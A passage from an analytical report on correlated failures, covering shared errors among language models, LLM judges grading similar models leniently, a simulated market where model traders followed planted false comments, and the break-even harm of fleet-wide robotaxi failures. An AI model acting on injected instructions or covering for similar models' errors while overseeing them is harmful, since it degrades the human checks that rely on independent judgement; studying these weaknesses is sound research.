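For the original pair, independent errors would produce a 1% overlap, and correlation adds 4 percentage points. For the successors, independent errors would produce a 0.4% overlap, and correlation adds 5 points.

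The joint failure rate can never exceed the lower of the two models' error rates. It could rise in this example only because the new models' error rate (6%) was still above the old joint failure rate (5%), and even then ρ had to exceed 0.82. If the new models had each missed fewer than 50 questions, joint failures would have fallen no matter how correlated their errors were. More accurate models can therefore fail together more often, but only if accuracy improves modestly and correlation rises sharply.

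### Four measures of shared error

The joint failure rate is the most useful figure for someone who needs at least one of two models to be right. It is a poor measure of whether the models are alike, because two models that fail often will often fail together by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to compare two people's judgements of the same cases, corrects for this. Applied to errors, it counts a question as agreement if both models get it right or both get it wrong, and then subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

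κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The original pair agree in this sense on 90% of questions. Independent models with the same error rates would agree on 82%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa equals ρ when the two error rates are equal and is closer to zero when they differ. Unequal error rates also lower the maximum possible ρ. If one model errs on 100 questions and the other on 50, ρ cannot exceed 0.69, even if the first model also errs on all 50.

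Neither figure depends on which wrong answers the models gave. The specific answers matter to a user who compares them, because two different answers show that at least one model is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the original pair did so on 30 of their 50 joint failures, the rate would be 60%. Random choices among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

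Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, also accounts for how confident the models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for multiple-choice questions, where a model assigns a probability to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

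CAPA uses the same formula as kappa but defines agreement differently. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that they would do so if each kept its actual accuracy but spread its errors evenly over the wrong options.

If the models put all their probability on the answer they give, the original pair's observed agreement is 0.88 (850 shared right answers and 30 shared wrong ones). Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3, or 0.813, so their CAPA is 0.36. The table assumes that the successors give the same wrong answer on 45 of their 54 joint failures.

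| | Original pair | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 6% |
| Joint failure rate | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| ρ, and kappa on errors | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 83% |
| CAPA | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The last row matters most when people use one model to check another, because comparing the models' answers cannot reveal these errors.

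### How accuracy and difficulty can imitate correlation

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two that are each right half the time. Kappa and CAPA subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

The effect of question difficulty is harder to remove, because hard questions alone can make errors coincide, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. If two models each had an independent 50% chance of getting each of 200 hard questions wrong, and made no errors on the other 800, each would get about 100 questions wrong, including about 50 that both got wrong. The original pair had the same figures, so differences in question difficulty could account for their entire ρ of 0.44.

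Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. In addition, some answer keys contain mistakes. Two perfect models would have a ρ of 1 on a benchmark with a few wrong labels, because both would be marked wrong on exactly those questions. This distortion grows as models make fewer real errors.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, corrected for question difficulty with item response theory, a method that exam designers use. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, predicts how often models should be right, and leaves only the agreement that those estimates can't explain. When they reanalysed the two public leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

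This doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty of a question is estimated from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample shares a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which appeared almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but the correlation reappeared as models from other companies were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

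On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had the more varied models, the remaining similarities followed who had built the models rather than the subject of the questions. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real monoculture. They could not tell whether there was any on the other leaderboard, Stanford's HELM.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used another method to correct for tempting answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and counted only the pair's matching wrong answers in excess of that estimate. This method would not detect a flaw common to all 38 models, because the estimate would already include its effect.

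Whether to make these corrections depends on the purpose. If a hospital asks two models about the same patient and both are wrong, it is no better off if the cause was a hard case rather than similar training, so it should use the uncorrected figure. A buyer choosing between suppliers should correct for difficulty, since changing supplier won't help with questions that every model gets wrong.

### More accurate models have more similar errors

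Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, compared with 13% for random choices. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

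They then used a regression to estimate how each feature is related to shared errors. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often on Helm and about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks.

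The trend might arise because accurate models fail only on the trickiest questions, which have the most tempting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole trend. But the reanalysis by Jo and colleagues also covered this study's measure, and the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

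Shared errors make grading less reliable when one model grades another, which is now common because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that this is partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

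### Seven models in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues looked for correlation in the trading decisions of seven language models. They gave the models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the share's recent trend and volatility, and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, then correlated what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

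The correlation was higher in pairs of models with better scores on general ability tests. Ability and having the same maker together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but having the same maker had no detectable effect of its own.

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared error than they may seem. The behaviour left after removing the price gap can include sensible choices that two good traders would tend to share, such as trading less when prices are volatile. A weak model that answers erratically will also correlate poorly with all the other models. Finally, each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

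The researchers also ran a market of 100 trading rounds in which the share's underlying value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were copies of a language model, and the rest traded at random. The more model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the underlying value. The model traders all received the same accurate signal and reacted in the same sensible direction, so correlation helped here.

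In another version, every trader received eight comments each round falsely claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for one model, 54% for another and 42% for the third.

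Each run used copies of a single model, so the market results show what happens when identical traders share information, not when different models do. The false comments also included an instruction to act on the lower estimate, so it isn't surprising that the traders complied. The experiment supports the conclusion that similarity between traders can steady or destabilise a market, depending on whether the shared information is true, but it doesn't show that more capable models make markets riskier.

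### Forecasts and rough estimates

Predictions about real events avoid some of the problems of exams because they have no multiple-choice options to guess among. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

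Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions. Spiro's measure of error, the forecast minus the outcome, also produces correlation by itself. If two people answered 50% to every question, their errors would always be identical, even if neither had copied the other and they shared no false belief. Part of the 0.77 must reflect events that were hard for anyone to predict.

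Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He followed 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the crowd's movement towards the truth could explain this. With so few questions, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models he tested, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

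*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. The average errors of 15 small models on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases counted for less. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around its average, so averaging them removed the scatter but left the bias. Averaging all 15 models barely reduced the bias either, whereas independent biases would have shrunk nearly fourfold. An audit found probable mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain the result.

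### When every model is wrong

As with fleets B and C, pairwise correlations don't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each err on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and every pair errs together on 50. If all three err on the same 50 questions and each makes its other 50 errors alone, a majority vote is wrong 50 times. If each pair instead errs together on a different 50 questions, the vote is wrong 150 times, more often than any single model. In both cases each pair has a ρ of 0.44.

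*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong a ceiling on what combining models can achieve. If all the models fail on the same 5% of questions, neither a vote among their answers nor a program that sends each question to the most suitable model can be right more than 95% of the time.

One study tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted only 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. Estimates based only on pairs were therefore too low by more than half.

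The figure is uncertain because it is based on 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few mistakes in the answer key could also change it noticeably, since a wrong key makes every model appear to fail.

Question format also has a large effect. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. When many models answer a multiple-choice question, at least one is likely to guess correctly, which hides the questions that none of them can answer without guessing.

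### Does it matter who made the model?

People who want independent checks often choose models from different companies, and the studies disagree about how much this helps.

| Study | Models compared | Effect of a shared developer or model family |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | Same wrong answer 6.6 points more often |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 | Same wrong answer 2.2 points more often |
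| Chen, mixed questions | 15 | ρ of 0.53 instead of 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 15 | ρ of 0.40 instead of 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 | ρ of 0.36 instead of 0.26 |
| Ross and colleagues | 7 | None detected |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 | None detected |

The studies probably disagree mostly because they differ in size. A small effect that shows up among hundreds of models is easy to miss among a few. Ross and colleagues list eight models in their appendix, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to show that the company doesn't matter, and the evidence as a whole suggests that it matters a little.

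The developer's name also doesn't reliably show what two models have in common, because many developers build on the same open model. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, slightly more than sharing a developer did.

A lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made no clear difference. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint errors, and the models' individual error rates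 for the rest. The joint error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so a buyer would learn far more from testing the pair they plan to use than from checking who made the models.

Similar writing may be a better sign than a shared developer that two models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, since a compression program saves more space when two texts share patterns. They then subtracted the savings expected from length and the mix of characters alone, leaving a measure of how differently the two models build their responses.

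Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, and weakened to about −0.11 with a better measure of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This is a useful reduction for a method that needs no answer key, but most of the wrong votes remain.

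### Monoculture without a shock

The usual argument against monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the applicant highest on its ranking who is still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same one.

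Suppose there are three applicants, worth 10, 3 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own staff rank them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 85% of the time.

If both firms use their own staff, the first to choose hires an applicant worth 8 on average. The second gets an average of 3.64, partly because it sometimes notices the best applicant after the first firm has missed them. The total is 11.64. If both use the algorithm, the first firm's average rises to 8.5, but the second always gets the middle applicant, worth 3, so the total falls to 11.5. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If one firm went back to its own staff while its rival kept the algorithm, its average would fall from 5.75 to about 5.67.

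The loss arises because the second firm no longer has an independent opinion that could correct the first firm's mistake. The loss here is small, about 1%, and a much more accurate algorithm would more than make up for it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow such advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. The paper doesn't settle whether the same is true of other kinds of market.

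Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas by having 20 language models score real résumés and job descriptions. In their simulations, firms hired the best applicants least reliably when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than diversity.

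They also measured how many applicants no firm would interview. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When the firms used a random mix of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants must have been unsuitable for the job, and human recruiters would have rejected many of them too. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to judge differently. Applicants who did get offers benefited from monoculture, because they tended to get several and could choose the employer they preferred.

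### From benchmark answers to deployed systems

A correlation measured on a benchmark applies to that benchmark's mix of questions. If half the questions are very hard, two models will look more correlated than they would on a company's routine work, where hard cases may be rare. Benchmarks also usually count every error equally, although in a hospital a shared mistake about a drug dose matters more than one about a date.

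How models are deployed can also affect how similar their errors are. Two companies might give the same model different instructions, documents and tools, which could make its errors less alike. They might also connect different models to the same news feed or medical database, and a mistake in that source could mislead all of them, as the false comments did in the simulated market. Tieman and Markou suggest that a bias shared by AI agents could compound when they exchange messages or code, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Questioning each model separately can't measure this effect.

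Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples of their own task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models to classify the mood of financial news, and found that their errors were more widely correlated than those of image classifiers built with various methods. But they trained all eight on the same examples, so the result may not apply to companies that train on private data. In another test, they built eight versions of a house-price model, each lacking a different piece of information, such as the age of the houses. The errors of all eight were still moderately to strongly correlated, so small differences in data may not make models independent.

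Shared errors are also hard to measure in deployed systems because there is usually no answer key. As a partial solution, Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and an auditor can count such cases without knowing which claim is true. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves can pass the check and still share many errors.

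Benchmarks also can't show whether a shared defect would make systems fail at the same time. Two chatbots may give the same wrong answer to a rare question months apart, but two trading systems that misread the same announcement would fail within seconds of each other.

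## How large a fleet-wide failure would cancel the gain in average safety?

At Waymo's present size, a fleet-wide failure that happened once in ten years would have to cause about 420 crashes with serious injuries or deaths to cancel the company's safety gain over human drivers. That is about one such crash for every ten cars in the fleet. No robotaxi failure so far has caused nearly that many, but a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how often one will happen.

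### The break-even calculation

Let q be the yearly chance of a fleet-wide failure, H the harm it would do, and G the harm that the fleet prevents in an ordinary year. The failure cancels the gain when

q × H = G

Waymo estimates that over 271.3 million miles its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 0.2 fewer per million miles. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a similar figure of 50 million a quarter. At 4 million miles a week, G is about 42 serious crashes avoided a year. If the failure happens once in ten years, q is 0.1, and H has to be 420 serious crashes to cancel the gain.

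Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). For the table, we assume that each car will keep driving as much as it does now.

| How often the failure happens | Serious crashes needed to cancel the gain, 4,000 cars | The same, 20,000 cars | Crashes as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 42 | 210 | 1% |
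| Once in 10 years | 420 | 2,100 | 11% |
| Once in 50 years | 2,100 | 10,500 | 53% |
| Once in 100 years | 4,200 | 21,000 | 105% |

A failure that came once a century could not cancel the gain even if every car had a serious crash.

Cars also have to be moving to crash. If they average 15 miles an hour while driving (an assumption), about 1,600 of the 4,000 are on the move at a typical moment, so 420 crashes would involve about a quarter of the moving cars. Losing a network connection is unlikely to cause that many crashes, because the cars would stop. A fault in steering, braking or obstacle detection might, especially on fast roads.

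The estimate of G is uncertain. It is based on only about three serious crashes by Waymo's cars, but even if their true rate were three times as high, G would still be about 38. Empty miles could lower G further. Hubbard reported that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and people who drive themselves would not drive those miles. If half of all Waymo's miles replace no human driving, G falls to about 20, and a failure that happens once in ten years would cancel the gain if it caused only 200 serious crashes. The true figure depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, since taxi drivers also drive empty miles.

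Mass stoppages happen more often than once in ten years; San Francisco had two within seven months, in December 2025 and July 2026. If there were two a year, each would have to do as much harm as 21 serious crashes to cancel the gain in average safety. The worst known consequence of either San Francisco stoppage was an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Even if that patient died, the harm would be far less than that of 21 serious crashes. This comparison leaves out the hours that other people lost in traffic.

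### Does a larger fleet make the trade worse?

If harm is proportional to the number of cars that fail, fleet size doesn't change the share of cars that would have to fail to cancel the safety gain. Five times as many cars prevent five times as many crashes, and a failure that affects the same share of them does five times the damage. Growth can lower that share only if harm rises faster than the number of failed cars, for instance once they block every alternate route through a city.

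Suppose that one city's whole fleet stops once in ten years, and that the first 1,000 stopped cars cause no serious harm, but every five cars beyond that lead to one death or serious injury, mostly because ambulances arrive late. At Waymo's average rate, each car prevents about 0.1 serious crashes in ten years.

| Cars in the city | Serious crashes prevented in ten years | Deaths and serious injuries from the stoppage |
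|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 210 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 525 | 800 |

The stoppage cancels the gain once the fleet exceeds about 2,100 cars. The fleet reaches this point only because each car added past the threshold causes more harm than it prevents. If it took twenty extra cars to cause one injury, instead of five, each added car would prevent more harm than it caused, and the fleet could grow indefinitely without reaching break-even.

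In September, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Nobody has measured how many stopped cars either city could absorb, and the closest attempt is a simulation of Manhattan.

### How many disabled cars would gridlock a city?

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, studied what would happen if many internet-connected cars stopped at once. They simulated a three-lane road, halted some of the cars at random and let the other drivers steer around them. All traffic stopped in about 85% of the simulations, across a wide range of traffic levels.

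Stopped cars blocked all traffic when they happened to line up across every lane, too close together for another car to pass between them. A few cars can be enough to do this. If six cars stop in each lane of a two-lane road a kilometre long, there are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other. Each pair has just under a 3% chance of being within 14 metres, which is close enough to block the road. The chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 60%.

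The researchers then applied this formula to a street map of Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. That density is about 10% of what the streets can hold, or 30% of the cars on the road in medium traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of the network's streets stayed usable. In one run, however, 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

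The risk rises steeply with the share of cars that a single cause can disable. The researchers estimate that disabling a network serving 5% of connected cars would break up the city less than 10% of the time. Each of the four largest carmakers accounts for about 10% of the vehicles registered in the state. Disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would break up the city more than 40% of the time, and disabling two makers' cars would do so more than 95% of the time. Emergency vehicles would have trouble sooner. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Connected vehicles could be hacked into gridlock* reports that stalling 10% of all cars at rush hour would stop them from getting through.

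Robotaxi fleets are still well short of these numbers. In Manhattan, 2,500 cars would be about 42 per square kilometre. Waymo's 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area serve more than 860 square kilometres, or about 1.4 cars per square kilometre. Five times as many cars would bring that to about 7. Because robotaxis gather downtown and at large events, they can block a district even when there are far too few of them to block the city. Citywide gridlock is a more realistic concern for ordinary connected cars, of which the United States already had over 40 million in 2019.

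The simulation assumes that cars stop wherever they are. They would block fewer streets if they pulled over, and might block more if they all hesitated at junctions. The 13-car threshold also leaves out the queues that build up behind a blockage, so serious trouble would begin below it. There has been no real event to compare the simulation with.

Although the researchers had hacking in mind, their calculation depends only on the cars stopping, so it applies equally to a faulty software update. Some carmakers already send updates over the air. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it in little more than an hour. A carmaker that sent a similar update to all its cars at once could disable many of them before anyone noticed. The simulation can't show how likely this is, and the break-even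 calculation also requires that probability.

### Why safe miles are weak evidence about joint failures

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the classic calculation of how much driving it takes to demonstrate safety. At the time, crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

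Waymo now covers that distance in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which is 400 years of driving for the hundred cars and about 42 years for Waymo at its present pace. A large fleet has therefore solved much of the problem they described for ordinary crashes, because every car adds evidence.

Operating a fleet for longer provides evidence about fleet-wide failures, such as those caused by fleet B's shared flaw, but adding cars provides almost none. This evidence is therefore measured in fleet-years (years of operation by the whole fleet, whatever its size) rather than miles.

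If such failures happen at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3, which gives a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3 / (years without a failure)

Kalra and Paddock get their 275 million miles the same way, by dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Five years without a fleet-wide failure give an upper limit of 3 divided by 5, or 0.6 failures a year, which is more than one every two years. At that rate, failures causing only 70 serious crashes each would cancel Waymo's gain. Lowering the limit to one failure every ten years would take 30 years without a failure.

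Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020 and has not had a mass crash in the about six years since. The early years should probably count for less, because the fleet was small then and some joint failures, such as a queue for remote assistance, become likely only when there are many cars.

Software releases weaken the evidence further. If a release went out last week, any new fault in it has had only a week to appear, however long the company's record. The earlier record is still relevant, because a new release doesn't change the power grid or the number of remote staff, and because the safety of past releases is some evidence of how carefully the company makes them. Suppose the company has issued one release a month for five years and none of the 60 caused a fleet-wide failure. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 5% on the chance that the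 next one will. With twelve releases a year, that again allows about 0.6 failures a year. The limit holds only if the company tests new releases as carefully as old ones and they are no more ambitious.

### Combining the record with other evidence

Besides the driving record, engineers may have simulations, inspections of the design and proofs that a simple safety system works. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor turns such knowledge into a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as the cars drive. But a convenient prior can contain assumptions that nobody has justified, and when failures are rare those assumptions can determine the answer.

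*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target", and then reports the most pessimistic result given by any prior that fits this statement.

They apply it to deaths and crashes per mile, but the same reasoning works for fleet-wide failures per year. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is no higher than a target ε, and let b be the highest rate that a regulator would accept. After t years without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below b is at least

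θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1−θ)e^(−bt)]

Suppose the assessor is initially 90% confident that a fleet-wide failure happens no more than once a century, and the regulator will accept one every ten years. Five years without a failure raise confidence that the fleet meets the regulator's limit from 90% to only about 93%. Reaching 95% takes just over eight failure-free years. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 33 such years to reach 95%.

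Most of the confidence in the first case comes from evidence about the design, so a regulator should examine that evidence at least as closely as the driving record. The 95% here is the assessor's probability that the rate is acceptable, unlike the 95% in the rule of three. That rule gives the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring.

Zhao and colleagues treat a major software update, or a move to another country, as a change in the failure rate. An assessor can still use the old record, but only as far as they can justify a belief about how the new rate compares with the old one. For each version, Zhao and colleagues assume that failures in different miles are independent, an assumption they acknowledge may not hold.

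Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence and let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. They point out that failures can cluster because a car stays in difficult conditions for a while, or because one error corrupts the software's internal state and makes the next error more likely. They find that assuming independence is harmless in some cases and dangerously optimistic in others.

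They also found that a long test without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose one program fails independently on 1 run in a million, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. Another fails on a tenth of its runs, but in such long stretches that a test of any practical length is either all successes or all failures, so it has a 90% chance of a perfect test. If the assessor could be testing either program, a perfect test of 3 million runs is evidence for the worse one. A few isolated failures would be more reassuring, because they would show that failures don't come in long stretches.

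A fleet with an all-or-nothing flaw, like fleet B, resembles the worse program. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a spotless record as proof that joint failures won't happen, and needs strong evidence about the design before the cars start driving.

### Is a better average enough?

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, makes the best-known argument for accepting imperfect driverless cars. Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. Starting early saved more lives in the long term in every future they modelled,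 and in the short term in most.

The model's case for an early start depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then a co-founder of a self-driving vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the work. It seems more important here that RAND does not include joint failures among the factors it lists, which are how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe other cars become.

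The two futures differ by 520,000 lives, so a joint failure would have to kill that many people to cancel the benefit of starting early. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered 80% of those miles at an average of 30 miles an hour, about 9 million would be moving at a typical moment, and a single failure that hit all of them would have to kill one person for every 18 cars. It would also have to be a failure that waiting until 2040 would have prevented, and a later start doesn't obviously make cars less alike.

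Public reaction could do more damage than the failure itself. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so she thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Something similar happened in California, where regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The company eventually closed. If a mass stoppage took Waymo's cars off the road for four months, as happened to Baidu's in Wuhan, there would be about 14 serious crashes that the cars would have prevented. H should include those crashes as well as the direct harm.

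Some critics reject the comparison of averages. The neurosurgeon whom Schneier quotes likens driverless cars to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. A co-author of *Driving Intelligence* replies that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. I think the neurosurgeon makes the stronger argument, since drug trials exist to compare deaths with and without the treatment. But trials are a poor way to detect a contaminated batch that poisons thousands of patients in one week. Drug regulators therefore inspect factories as well as reading trial results, and the same reasoning supports inspecting how a robotaxi company releases software and responds to emergencies, even when its average safety is excellent.

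Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, took a similar position after the San Francisco blackout. Both argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that operators whose fleets pass a certain size should meet extra permit requirements to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, and considers regulators "derelict" if they don't now demand proof that the cars could cope with one. Cummings wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures.

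In that article, both are concerned about conditions that Waymo's crash rates don't cover, such as a major earthquake, which no large robotaxi fleet has yet been through. Neither of them disputes the rates.

By a rough calculation, stopped robotaxis would have to cause about 550 deaths or serious injuries in each major San Francisco Bay Area earthquake to cancel the gain in average safety. Waymo's cars in the area prevent about 23 serious crashes a year if they still drive 30% of the company's miles. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake there of magnitude 6.7 or more between 2014 and 2043, or about one every 24 years. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake killed 63 people and injured about 3,800. Robotaxis could make such a disaster worse, but 550 more deaths or serious injuries seems unlikely with a fleet of 1,200. A much larger fleet might come closer if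 the harm rises steeply beyond some fleet size.

This doesn't refute Koopman and Cummings's argument, because the break-even calculation compares a fleet with no fleet. It can justify keeping the cars on the road, but not leaving a known weakness in place when the company could fix it and keep the cars running. Before the December blackout, Waymo could have tested its remote assistance with simulated requests from 800 cars at once without taking any cars out of service.

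## What reduces shared failures, and what does it cost?

Operators can reduce shared failures by making systems less alike, by limiting how many a fault can reach at once, or by making a joint failure less harmful. Each approach has a drawback. A dissimilar backup is often less accurate, a gradual software release delays safety fixes, and spare staff have little to do on most days. Dissimilar systems help only against causes that affect them differently, whereas limits on harm can work against causes that nobody foresaw.

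### Separate sensors in one car

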